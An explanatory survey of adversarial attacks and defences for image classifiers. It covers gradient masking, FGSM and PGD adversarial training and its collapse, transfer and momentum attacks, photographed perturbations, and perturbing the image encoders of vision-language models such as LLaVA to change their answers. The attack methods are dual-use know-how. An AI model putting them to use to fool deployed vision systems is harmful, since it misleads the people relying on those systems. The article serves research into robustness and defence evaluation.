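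Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth. Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so the input gradient is zero. The attacker can round the image on the forward pass but leave the rounding out of the backward pass. This gives the undefended classifier's gradient at the rounded image, which is accurate enough to guide the attack. The approximation makes each step less accurate, so the attack often needs more steps.

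Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a gradient attack is failing for this kind of reason:

- One-step attacks do better than iterated ones.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- Raising the limit does not raise the success rate.

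All five signs indicate a weak attack, but the defence may not be the cause. BIM showed the last sign on an ordinary Inception v3, where raising ε from 2 to 16 barely increased its success. The absence of these signs doesn't prove that a defence is sound either. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found that the list misses some cases of masking in defences that inject random noise, although researchers had begun to treat it as a conclusive test.

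Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, which uses PGD, was one defence that held up against attack. Athalye and colleagues found no sign of obfuscated gradients, and their attacks reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 47%, for an L∞ limit of 0.031 with pixels from 0 to 1. But PGD needs many gradients for every training image, so researchers had a strong incentive to achieve the same robustness by training with FGSM.

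### Training on FGSM examples

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on the average of two losses:

½ · loss(x, y) + ½ · loss(x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(x, y)), y)

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" computed new perturbations throughout training, so that the examples always targeted the network's current weights. For logistic regression, this means training against the worst permitted perturbation, because FGSM finds it exactly. For a deep network, a single FGSM step may not find the worst perturbation, so the network trains only against the one that step produces.

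On MNIST with ε = 0.25, training on FGSM examples reduced the error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped. Adding or subtracting ε at random from each pixel left the error at 86.2%, and drawing each change uniformly from between −ε and ε left it at 90.4%. Random changes mostly cancel out, so noisy images are rarely harder to classify than the originals. FGSM training also reduced the error on unmodified digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network trained this way averaged 0.78%.

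When the trained network was wrong about an adversarial example, its average confidence was still 81.4%. Its error was 19.6% on FGSM examples made for an ordinary network, slightly higher than on those made with its own gradient. The difference is small, but its direction suggests masking. The network was not tested against an iterated attack.

Kurakin and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet, replacing half the images in each batch with one-step adversarial examples aimed at the least likely class. They drew ε at random for each image, between 0 and 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, because a network trained with a fixed ε became robust only to that value. The table shows accuracy at ε = 16.

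| Attack | Ordinary training | Training on one-step examples |
|---|---|---|
| One step, least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterated, least likely class | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| BIM | 25.9% | 23.2% |

The trained network classified one-step examples almost as well as unmodified images, on which its accuracy was about 77.5%. It resisted iterated attacks no better than an ordinary network did. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterated examples. This took far more computation, did not make the network robust and reduced its accuracy on unmodified images.

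### Label leaking

A network that Kurakin and colleagues trained on FGSM examples was more accurate on FGSM images at ε = 8 (88.7%) than on unmodified images (76.6%).

Because FGSM uses the true label, its perturbation can reveal that label. In the toy classifier, the signs of the perturbation are (−, −, +, +) when the true class is A and (+, +, −, −) when it is B. A network that learned to recognise these two patterns could classify the image from the perturbation alone. Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. They count a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an example made with the true label but misclassifies one made from the same image without using that label.

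The effect disappeared when Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested with attacks targeting the least likely class, which do not require the true label. At ε = 8, accuracy on these adversarial images was 73.4%, a little below the 77.3% for unmodified images. The effect also disappeared with iterated attacks, probably because their perturbations are more varied and harder to recognise. Label leaking had also occurred in the 2014 MNIST network, but on at most 79 of 10,000 test images, too few to notice among its many errors. For testing, Kurakin and colleagues recommend replacing the true label with the network's own prediction.

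Label leaking cannot be the whole problem, because the ImageNet network in the previous table was trained without true-label attacks and still had no defence against iterative attacks.

### How training bends the loss

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) point out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that a network can achieve a low loss on one-step adversarial examples without becoming robust. It can instead develop a loss surface on which a single gradient step produces only weak adversarial examples. The training objective does not distinguish this from robustness, because the network's own weights determine how strong its training examples are. The paper compares this to reward hacking, in which a system maximises its formal objective in a way its designers did not intend.

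They found that a single step achieved 19% of the loss reached by an iterated attack on an ordinary Inception v3, and 7% on the network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on one-step examples. The cosine similarity between the one-step and iterated perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. Unlike distillation, this training had not shrunk the gradient, whose average length rose from 0.10 to 0.17. The loss curved sharply close to the image, so the gradient was large but pointed in a direction that was unhelpful to the attacker.

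This suggested a simple way to strengthen the attack. R+FGSM takes a random step away from the image before computing the gradient:

x′ = x + α · sign(random normal noise)

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇ loss(x′, y))

The two steps together never exceed ε, and the attack still needs only one gradient. On the one-feature curve with ε = 1 and α = 0.5, half of the random steps land at u = 0.5. The slope there is positive, so the remaining step reaches u = 1 and fools the classifier.

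The table shows error rates for the least-likely-class version on 10,000 ImageNet images. The limit was 16 out of 256 brightness levels, and the random step used half of it.

| Network | One step | Random step, then one gradient step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, trained on one-step examples | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
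| Inception ResNet v2, trained on one-step examples | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

On the Inception v3 trained on one-step attacks, a random first step helped the attacker more than a step along the gradient. The random step also helped against ordinary networks, so some curvature of the loss near the data is normal, but training on one-step attacks makes it much worse.

Training on the stronger R+FGSM attack did not solve the problem. An MNIST network trained this way classified over 90% of R+FGSM examples correctly but only 18.0% of those made by 20 steps of PGD. Tramèr and colleagues had more success when they added examples made on other, fixed networks, which the network being trained cannot weaken. On Inception v3, this raised the loss from a single-step attack from 7% to between 13% and 18% of the loss from an iterated attack. The method mainly protects against examples from other models,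 and white-box iterated attacks still worked.

One-step adversarial training takes time to damage a network. In *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, Vivek and Babu (2020) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and compared its losses under FGSM and PGD attacks. The two losses were similar early in training but far apart by the end. In a PGD-trained network, the loss rose steadily as the FGSM step grew longer, but in the finished FGSM-trained network it no longer did.

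### Random starts and sudden collapse

In 2020 Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter made one-step training competitive with PGD. *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks* (Schwinn, Raab and Eskofier, 2020) describes their method as starting each perturbation at a random point in the whole permitted range and taking a single step of 1.2ε. This produces a much wider variety of perturbations than R+FGSM, which keeps them close to the corners of the permitted region.

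The method depends on the right step size and architecture, and it can fail abruptly. Schwinn and colleagues say it needs regular checks with PGD so that training can stop before a collapse. They also found that many of the resulting networks masked their gradients. These networks resisted gradient attacks but not SPSA, an attack that uses only the network's outputs, so a check with PGD alone would miss the problem.

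The abrupt failure is known as catastrophic overfitting. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Accuracy against ten steps of PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, or pass through the training data. In a repeat run, most of the fall happened within 75 batches. Over one interval of 100 batches, accuracy against PGD dropped from 44% to 11% while accuracy on unmodified images rose from 73% to 80%.

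During that interval, the cosine similarity between the training attack's direction and PGD's fell from 0.82 to zero. The training examples had become harmless, so the network was in effect training on unmodified images. Testing with only three steps of PGD would have been badly misleading at this stage, because accuracy against that weak attack rose to 86%.

### Explanations and remedies

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, trace the collapse to attacks that always use the same perturbation size. They tested a collapsed network that had been trained at ε = 8/255, using FGSM steps of other sizes. Accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. The network had learned to keep the loss low where the training examples landed, but the loss was still high in a region between those examples and the original image. PGD stops at intermediate points and can find that region.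 They call this failure epsilon overfitting, and it resembles the problem that led Kurakin and colleagues to vary ε on ImageNet.

Teymourian and colleagues summarise two well-known earlier remedies. GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed in 2020, adds a term to the training loss that favours gradients pointing in similar directions throughout the permitted region. This counteracts the curvature directly but requires extra passes through the network. N-FGSM, which de Jorge and colleagues proposed in 2022, starts from larger random noise and doesn't clip the final perturbation back to the limit. It requires less computation than GradAlign and makes the training examples more varied.

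SORA adjusts the step size during training. It compares the slope of the loss along the attack direction before and after the step, and calls the ratio v. If the loss is a straight line, v is 1. If the slope falls to half its value over a base step α₀, v is 0.5, and continuing at that rate would bring the slope to zero after 2α₀. That is where the loss should peak, so the method sets the maximum step to

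α₀ / (1 − v)

up to a fixed cap, and then draws a random step below this maximum for each feature. Both slopes come from gradients that one-step training computes anyway. Teymourian and colleagues report that SORA prevented collapse on every dataset and architecture they tried with a single group of settings.

The same two gradients give an early warning. In one FGSM run, the cosine between them began to fall at about batch 3,775, some 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy separated. GradAlign's measure began to fall at the same point in that run, although Teymourian and colleagues present theirs as earlier than other indicators. The clearer advantage of their measure is that it adds almost no computation. Pan also saw gradient directions diverge beforehand, but over only 200 to 300 batches, which is too short a period for once-per-epoch checks to catch reliably.

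In Pan's explanation, the training loss does almost nothing to pull the collapsed weights back toward robust ones. An average of recent weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy against PGD throughout the collapse. Moving in a straight line from this average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness.

The remedy is to reset the weights to their average whenever accuracy against PGD on held-out images falls more than 8 percentage points below its best. Pan combined this with a one-step method that penalises differences between the logits for original and perturbed images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none collapsed with it. In one run, raising the threshold to 10 points delayed the reset by one epoch and reduced final accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.61% to 7.94%.

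The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. Apart from Pan's own method, the figures come from a benchmark that Pan co-wrote.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% |
| FGSM from a random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% |
| Pan's method with resets | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |
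| PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |

Plain FGSM does not score near zero because each run kept the version of the network that did best against PGD during training. Random starts gave results that varied widely between runs on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 5.33 points. The rows above PGD training show that one-step training can now match PGD, and Pan's method took about half as long. They do not show that one-step attacks make better training examples than PGD, because averaging the weights adds six points to PGD training on CIFAR-10.

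The evidence for the reset is weaker than the evidence for the collapse. Pan acknowledges that four runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet the reset never took effect, so those results reflect the underlying training method. The reset also does not work for plain FGSM training, where Pan measured the drift, because the average eventually drifts as well. One run without resets lost its robustness on test images while still scoring well against PGD on the held-out images, so this loss would not have triggered a reset.

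Other recent work looks at what the network learns. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) groups the collapse with backdoor attacks, in which someone plants a pattern in the training data so that the network responds to the pattern instead of the image. The comparison fits label leaking and the observation by Teymourian and colleagues that a collapsed network can be more accurate on FGSM images than on unmodified ones. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsed network has almost completely stopped using features that several classes share, which could be a cause or a result of the collapse. These accounts are largely compatible, since a network could drift towards weights that respond to the training perturbation and make the loss more curved in the process.

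### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) gives a recent example of apparent robustness. Its image classifiers learn by trial and error. The network samples a class for each image, choosing at random half the time, and receives a reward of 1 if the class is correct. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network trained this way kept 55.77% accuracy under an L2 version of PGD, compared with 5.00% for the same architecture after ordinary supervised training. It lost only about two percentage points of accuracy on unmodified images.

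This advantage almost disappears under attacks that do not use the network's own gradient. The table compares the two networks under several attacks. Perturbation limits vary between rows, so figures can only be compared within a row.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, L2 | 5.00% | 55.77% |
| PGD, L∞, ε = 8/255 | 13.35% | 15.76% |
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 15.42% | 16.71% |
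| Square Attack, without gradients | 11.6% | 11.96% |
| L2 PGD examples made on a supervised network | 5.81% | 8.29% |

The last row shows the supervised network's results on examples made with its own gradient. The examples that so often fool the reinforcement-learning network are within the same L2 limit as the PGD attack that failed on more than half the images, so adversarial examples existed within that limit and PGD failed to find them.

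Zou and colleagues reach the same conclusion and attribute PGD's failure to small gradients with unstable directions. During the attack, the cosine between successive gradients was about −0.2 for the reinforcement-learning network and 0.8 for the supervised one. A fixed step that overshoots can also make gradients keep reversing. The step here was 0.3 in L2 distance, nearly as long as the average total perturbation of 0.33 that Carlini and Wagner needed to reach a random target on their CIFAR-10 network. Overshooting would explain why Auto-PGD, which shortens its steps, removes most of the reinforcement-learning network's advantage.

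The L2 test appears to be weak. Its limit was 7.0 with pixel values from 0 to 1, which is equivalent to an average change of about 32 brightness levels out of 255. The limit is over 20 times the distance Carlini and Wagner needed, yet a ResNet-18 with ordinary supervised training classified 46% of images correctly. A failing attack is a simpler explanation than the one Zou and colleagues give, that the architecture has some natural robustness. The reinforcement-learning network shows another of the warning signs, since raising the limit from 0.5 to 7.0 reduced its accuracy only from 71% to 56%.

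Adding FGSM examples to the training improved the results. The reinforcement-learning network then kept 32.41% accuracy under Square Attack and 30.88% on adversarial examples from the supervised network. A supervised network trained on FGSM examples kept 19.55% and 9.53% on the same two tests. This robustness does not depend on hiding the gradient, but reinforcement learning may not be the cause. The reinforcement-learning networks trained for 2,000 epochs and the supervised ones for 100, so the more robust network probably saw about twenty times as many adversarial examples.

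## Whether a perturbation survives another model or a camera

An attacker who cannot see a network's weights can compute a perturbation on a different network and hope it transfers, meaning that it also fools the target. Attacks on physical systems face a related difficulty because a camera alters the image before it reaches the classifier.

### Why one perturbation can fool two networks

Different networks learn similar class boundaries around an ordinary image, so a direction that crosses one boundary often crosses the other. In the toy classifier, the weights for A minus those for B are (2, 1, −1, −1). Suppose a second classifier also puts A ahead by 0.3, but with weights of (1, 2, −1, 1). The FGSM perturbation made on the first classifier, (−ε, −ε, +ε, +ε), reduces the second classifier's lead by

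ε(1 + 2 + 1 − 1) = 3ε

The change to the fourth pixel weakens the attack on the second classifier because that pixel's weights have opposite signs in the two classifiers. The second classifier changes its answer once ε exceeds 0.1, compared with 0.06 for the first. The perturbation therefore transfers at ε = 0.12 but not at ε = 0.08.

Each deep network also has its own irregularities. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) describe small regions near an image where one network makes errors and others do not. BIM follows the source network's loss closely and can end up in such a region. They call this overfitting because the perturbation fits the source network too closely to work well on others, much as an overfitted model fits its training data too closely to work well on test data. FGSM takes one coarse step, so it fits the source network less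 well but relies less on that network's peculiarities.

The size of the perturbation may matter too. FGSM moves a pixel by the full ε, but BIM can move it much less if its derivative changes sign between steps. At the same ε, BIM's perturbation is then smaller in L2 distance and has less effect on a network it was not designed for.

### The 2016 Inception study

Kurakin and colleagues measured transfer in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, using 1,000 images and the four Inception networks from their white-box tests. Two of the networks, A and B, share the standard Inception v3 design. The perturbation limit was ε = 16 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

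The transfer rate is the share of images that the other network also misclassified, among those that fooled the source network. The error rate covers all 1,000 images. The ranges are for all pairs of different networks.

| Attack | Transfer rate, all pairs | Error rate, all pairs | Transfer rate, A to B | Error rate, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 47–59% | 45–55% | 56% | 52% |
| BIM | 30–46% | 40–51% | 46% | 51% |
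| Iterated, least likely class | 9–15% | 27–35% | 13% | 32% |

FGSM has a clear lead over BIM in transfer rate but almost none in the target model's error rate, mainly because BIM fooled the source model, A, more often. A's error rate was 65% after FGSM and 78% after BIM. About 22% of images are misclassified without any attack, so FGSM turned roughly 43% of all images from right to wrong on A, and BIM roughly 56%. Multiplying these figures by the transfer rates shows that about as many images transferred under each attack, 24% of all images for FGSM and 26% for BIM.

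The rest of the error on B comes mostly from the 22% or so of images that B gets wrong anyway, plus a few on which FGSM failed against A but happened to work against B. For the least-likely-class attack, the same calculation gives 10% plus 22%, which matches the reported 32%. Even that 10% may be too high, because the filter only requires the source model to have been right before the attack, so it could include images that B would have misclassified without a perturbation.

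The transfer rate is the better measure for an attacker who can discard failures before using the rest, while the error rate is better for one who perturbs every image. FGSM also keeps its lead under a stricter test, which counts an error only when the true class is not among B's five most likely answers. By that test, FGSM caused errors on 28% of images, compared with 17% for BIM and 12% for the least-likely-class attack.

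Larger perturbations transferred better, as they do in the toy example. Raising ε from 8 to 16 increased the number of images that fooled the source network by less than 1%, but it increased the number that also fooled the other network by more than 20%.

Dong and colleagues used 1,000 images that all their networks classified correctly, so existing errors didn't count as successful attacks. At the same ε, adversarial examples made on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 28.2% of the time with FGSM and 22.8% with BIM. FGSM had the higher rate in ten of the twelve pairs of ordinarily trained networks. Its advantage seems real but modest, and it depends on the pair.

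### Printing and photographing adversarial images

In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin and colleagues tested whether perturbations survive being photographed. They printed original and perturbed images side by side on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone under normal indoor lighting. Codes in the corners of each page let a program straighten the photograph and crop each image from it. They then ran the cropped images through Inception v3, the network they had used to make the perturbations.

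The main measure was the destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial images that the network classified correctly again after they were photographed. An image counted as successful if the network classified it correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. A lower rate is better for the attacker.

The table gives results for randomly chosen images at ε = 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, counting only the network's top answer.

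| Attack | Accuracy on digital adversarial images | Accuracy on photographed adversarial images | Accuracy on photographed originals | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| BIM | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Iterated, least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |

Printing and photographing the images reversed the attacks' order of effectiveness. The least-likely-class attack fooled the network on nearly every digital image, but in the photographs it lowered accuracy by only about 11 points compared with photographs of unaltered images.

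Each setting used 102 images, but the destruction rate was calculated from fewer because it excludes images that never fooled the network and photographs that the program could not crop (usually 3% to 6%, and never more than 10%). At ε = 16, the published percentages fit counts of about 6 out of 48 for FGSM, 21 out of 52 for BIM and 52 out of 72 for the least-likely-class attack, which give 95% confidence intervals of roughly 6–25%, 28–54% and 61–81%. These intervals do not overlap, so the order of the attacks is well supported, but the exact rates are uncertain. At ε = 4, the rates for FGSM and BIM were 46.7% and 52.4%, too close to separate with samples of this size. The experiment also used only one printer, one model of phone and one network.

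A further test used only images that looked especially promising for the attacker. The network had to classify the original correctly and misclassify the adversarial version with at least 80% confidence, with the true class outside its top five predictions. This selection lowered FGSM's destruction rate to 5.1% but raised BIM's to 60.0% and the least-likely-class attack's to 87.5%. The increases are larger than chance would usually produce in samples of this size, so high confidence on the digital image is a poor sign that a perturbation from these two attacks will survive. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterated attacks often reach high confidence through delicate combinations of pixel values that a photograph disrupts.

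They also applied simpler changes to 1,000 digital images. Adjusting brightness or contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the adversarial examples made by FGSM and BIM, and fewer than 20% of those aimed at the least likely class. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed many more, up to 80–90% for iterated attacks. This makes sense for blur, which averages neighbouring pixels. If one pixel rises by 16 and the next falls by 16, the changes cancel, but if both rise by 16, the change remains. Iterated attacks produce finer patterns than FGSM, so blur removes more of their perturbation.

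None of the attacks accounted for the camera, so an attack designed to survive printing should do better. Kurakin and colleagues also showed some of their printed images to a phone app that ran a different network, and the images fooled it too. A perturbation can therefore survive a camera and a change of model together, but this demonstration doesn't measure how often.

### Transfer to adversarially trained networks

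Another network's gradient can be more useful to an attacker than the target's own. Tramèr and colleagues tested an Inception v3 network trained on one-step adversarial examples, using the one-step least-likely-class attack with changes limited to 16 out of 256 brightness levels. The network's error rate was 26.6% when the attack used its own gradient and 36.3% when the attack used the gradient of an ordinary Inception v4. Adversarial training had masked the v3 network's gradient but had no effect on Inception v4's.

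Adversarial examples from the masked network also transferred less well to Inception v4, giving it an error rate of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for examples from an ordinary Inception v3.

Adding a random first step greatly strengthens white-box attacks on such networks, but it reduced transfer in all 20 pairs of networks. One likely cause is that the random step and the gradient step each had size ε/2, so they cancelled out on about half of the pixels.

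Ensemble adversarial training was meant to protect a model against transferred attacks by training it on adversarial examples made on other, fixed networks. For an Inception ResNet v2, it reduced the worst error rate under a set of such attacks to 27.0%, from 34.5% with ordinary one-step training. Without an attack, 20.2% of images were misclassified. FGSM was the strongest transferred attack in these tests, so the defence looked effective partly because iterated attacks transferred badly. Researchers soon found ways to improve those attacks.

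### Momentum

Dong and colleagues added momentum to BIM, creating the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM). It keeps a running total g of past gradients and takes the sign of the total:

gₙ₊₁ = μ · gₙ + ∇ₓ loss(xₙ, y) / ‖∇ₓ loss(xₙ, y)‖₁

xₙ₊₁ = clip(xₙ + α · sign(gₙ₊₁))

Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm stops steps with unusually large gradients from dominating the total. The constant μ sets how much of the old total carries over. If μ is 0, the method is BIM. Transfer was best at around μ = 1, which adds up all the gradients so far with equal weight.

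Suppose a pixel's scaled derivatives over four steps are proportional to 3, −1, −1 and 2. BIM moves the pixel up, down, down and up, so it finishes where it started. With momentum at μ = 1, the running totals are 3, 2, 1 and 3, which are all positive, so the pixel moves up every time.

Adding momentum to BIM raised the success rate of examples made on Inception v3 and tested on Inception v4 from 22.8% to 48.8%, compared with 28.2% for FGSM. The attack still fooled Inception v3 every time. BIM's transfer rate fell as the number of steps rose from 1 to 10, but with momentum it stayed high. Successive perturbations also pointed in more similar directions. Dong and colleagues think this helps the attack escape regions peculiar to the source model. They also mention that it makes the perturbation larger in L2 distance, which could itself improve transfer. Their experiments do not separate the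 two effects.

Attacking several networks at once gives better evidence for the overfitting account. In one experiment, the logits of three source networks were averaged and the resulting attack was tested on a fourth. With Inception v3 held out, FGSM succeeded on 45.7% of images, BIM on 72.1% and MI-FGSM on 87.9%. BIM beat FGSM whichever network was held out. FGSM's perturbations are at least as large as BIM's, so size cannot explain BIM's advantage. Following the loss closely helps transfer when the loss reflects several networks, because a region where only one network's loss is high raises the combined loss less.

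MI-FGSM with six source networks also weakened the case for ensemble adversarial training. It fooled three held-out networks trained that way on 23% to 40% of images, compared with 6% to 15% for FGSM. Tramèr and colleagues had found no benefit from combining three sources against their networks, so using momentum together with more sources probably matters.

### Random changes to the input

If small changes to an image destroy a perturbation, as in the camera experiment, another remedy is to apply such changes while computing it. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) does this with random resizing and padding. At each step, with a probability of one half, the attack enlarges the 299-pixel-wide image to a random size below 330 pixels and pads it with zeros to 330. It computes the gradient through this altered copy but applies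 the step to the image at its original size. A pattern that depends on the exact position of each pixel no longer raises the loss reliably, so the attack favours patterns that still raise it after small shifts.

The table shows how often examples made on Inception v3 fooled three other networks at ε = 15 on the 0 to 255 scale. All the networks classified the original images correctly.

| Attack | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | Inception ResNet v2, ensemble adversarial training |
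|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 23.5% | 21.7% | 3.6% |
| BIM | 14.8% | 8.9% | 1.5% |
| BIM with random resizing | 35.5% | 21.4% | 2.8% |
| BIM with momentum | 36.6% | 27.5% | 4.7% |
| BIM with both | 63.9% | 47.9% | 7.0% |

Together, the two changes raised BIM's success rate on ordinary networks by a factor of four or five, but the defended network still resisted most of these attacks from a single source.

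Random resizing later became a default part of transfer attacks, but it can backfire. *The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one as source models for MI-FGSM at ε = 16/255, and averaged the error rate over four ImageNet classifiers with other architectures.

| Source network | Without resizing | With resizing at every step |
|---|---|---|
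| Ordinary | 44.0% | 58.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 76.0% | 65.7% |

Their proposed explanation is that resizing weakens the attack by shifting the gradient away from the one for the actual image, but also helps it by averaging out noise in the gradient. A robust network's gradient has little noise, so the averaging helps very little and the shift still weakens the attack. They present this only as a candidate explanation, and the reversal did not appear on CIFAR-100, where resizing changed transfer by at most 1.5 percentage points.

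The robust source remained better than the ordinary one even with resizing. Tramèr and colleagues saw the opposite with the network trained on one-step examples, and gradient masking in that network could explain the difference. Anyone who leaves resizing on when testing a defence with a robust source will overestimate the defence, by about ten points in this case.

The table covers all images, including those the targets misclassify even without a perturbation. When Jiang and Chen counted only images that each target classified correctly, the average loss from resizing grew from 10.3 to 12.1 points and the average gain from 14.6 to 18.0.

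### When extra steps reduce transfer

In *The Power of Decaying Steps*, Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026) ran BIM with ε = 16/255 on a ResNet-50 for different numbers of steps and tested the resulting images on Inception v3. The success rate peaked at 37.1% with two steps and fell to 15.5% with twenty.

They blame the step size. The sign of a derivative gᵢ is gᵢ/|gᵢ|, so BIM's step for pixel i is the same as an ordinary gradient step with a multiplier of

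α / |gᵢ|

Near a maximum of the loss, the derivative shrinks, so the multiplier grows. Standard convergence proofs for gradient methods require multipliers that shrink over time. The growing multiplier causes the same overshooting that affects PGD with fixed steps.

Their remedy never lets a pixel's multiplier rise. In effect, each pixel moves by

α · mᵢ / (largest |mᵢ| so far)

where mᵢ is the running total from MI-FGSM. If the total for a pixel falls from 4 to 1, the pixel moves only a quarter as far as before, whereas MI-FGSM would still move it by the full α. They prove that this version converges when the loss is concave within the permitted region, which a deep network does not guarantee. (The printed algorithm also caps the multiplier at 1 from the start. Combined with gradients scaled to an L1 norm of 1, that would make the steps far too small to matter on a large image, so the experiments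 presumably used another scaling.)

The gains over MI-FGSM were modest. For examples crafted on ResNet-50, success rose from 36.3% to 41.3% on Inception v3 and from 59.4% to 67.2% on VGG-16, but only from 23.1% to 23.3% on PiT-B, a transformer. Adding the remedy to a stronger attack called MEF reduced its success on another transformer from 65.3% to 58.7%. The new method's initial steps were also two to four times as large as MI-FGSM's, so the decay may not account for all of the gains.

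Smaller perturbations could be a simpler explanation for the fall from 37.1% to 15.5%. Tao and colleagues define BIM with steps of ε divided by the number of steps, so a pixel reaches its limit only if its derivative never changes sign. If the signs were completely random, the typical change would be 0.71ε after two steps and 0.22ε after twenty. Real gradients change sign less often than that, but the perturbation would still tend to shrink as steps are added. Size cannot be the only factor, because transfer peaked at two steps, not one. Measuring transfer at equal L2 distance would help show how much of the decline comes from overfitting.

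Their comparison also shows that an attack's white-box success is a poor guide to how well it transfers. AutoAttack, the standard white-box test, fooled the source model on 99.5% of images but Inception v3 on only 13.9%, a lower rate than BIM's. OPS, a 2025 attack that averages gradients over many randomly altered copies of the image, reached 98.2% on Inception v3. It also fooled the Inception ResNet v2 with ensemble adversarial training on 95.3% of images, compared with 14.9% for MI-FGSM, so better attacks have almost eliminated that network's apparent resistance to transfer.

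### Multimodal models

Tao and colleagues also tested four models that match images with captions (ALBEF, TCL and two versions of CLIP), using photographs from Flickr30K. An attack succeeded if the correct match no longer ranked first. Each attack took ten steps of 2/255, with the total perturbation limited to 8/255.

Plain PGD succeeded 52% to 92% of the time on the model used to make the perturbation, but only 2% to 21% of the time on other models. The strongest earlier attack in the comparison, SA-AET, reached 24% to 99% on other models, and decaying steps raised the minimum to 31%. Perturbations transferred most easily between ALBEF and TCL, and least easily from the CLIP models to those two.

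These attacks also change the text, so the higher figures do not measure image perturbations alone. For attacks made on ALBEF and tested on TCL, even altering images and captions independently raised the success rate from 3.1% to 17.6% when the task was to find the caption for an image. Much of that increase probably comes from the changed captions.

All four models date from 2021 or 2022, so these rates are weak evidence about multimodal models of 2025 and 2026. Newer systems often attach an image encoder to a large language model, so an attacker may be able to affect the language model through the encoder. Tao and colleagues perturbed images to disrupt the encoders of two such models, LLaVA-1.5 and PrismVLM, and asked the full models questions about text in the images. PGD reduced accuracy from 47.3% to 22.1% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 56.9% to 26.1% for PrismVLM, while FGSM reduced it only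 to 37.2% and 41.3%, respectively. These results show that a perturbation aimed at an encoder can change the answers of the language model behind it, which suggests that systems sharing an encoder could share the weakness. However, the attacks were white-box, so the results do not measure transfer between models.

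## FGSM, BIM and JSMA compared

FGSM, BIM and JSMA all use a classifier's derivatives but differ in most other respects. The table describes each method in its original form.

| | FGSM | BIM | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative used | Signs of the input gradient | Signs of the input gradient, recomputed at every step | Jacobian: the target's row and the sum of the other rows |
| Distance limited | L∞ | L∞ | L0 |
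| Features changed per step | All, by ε | All, by a small α | Two, usually to the end of their range |
| Backward passes needed | One | One per step | Two per round |
| Default goal | Any wrong class | Any wrong class | One chosen class |
| Stopping rule | After one step | After a set number of steps | When the target wins, or at the pixel limit |
| Main weakness | The gradient becomes inaccurate over a long step | Fixed steps can stall or cycle | The pair search is too large for photographs |

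### Why one success rate cannot rank them

FGSM and BIM limit the size of the change, while JSMA fixes the target and lets the number of changed pixels vary. On the toy classifier, FGSM changes the answer once ε exceeds 0.06, but it alters all four pixels. Darkening only the first pixel also works, but its value has to change by 0.15. The FGSM perturbation is smaller in L∞ distance, the single-pixel perturbation is smaller in L0 distance, and there is no conversion between the two measures.

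FGSM also succeeds if the network predicts any wrong class, while JSMA has to make it predict a chosen target class. JSMA's 97% success rate on LeNet therefore doesn't mean it is a stronger attack than FGSM, which caused an 89% error rate on a maxout network. A fair test would use the same network, images, goal and distance measure for every attack, and compare the smallest perturbation each one needs to succeed.

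### One step, many steps and a slower optimiser

Carlini and Wagner compared FGSM, BIM and their own L∞ attack on 1,000 images from each of three datasets. For each image and target class, they searched for the smallest ε at which FGSM and BIM each reached the target, using steps of 1/256 for BIM.

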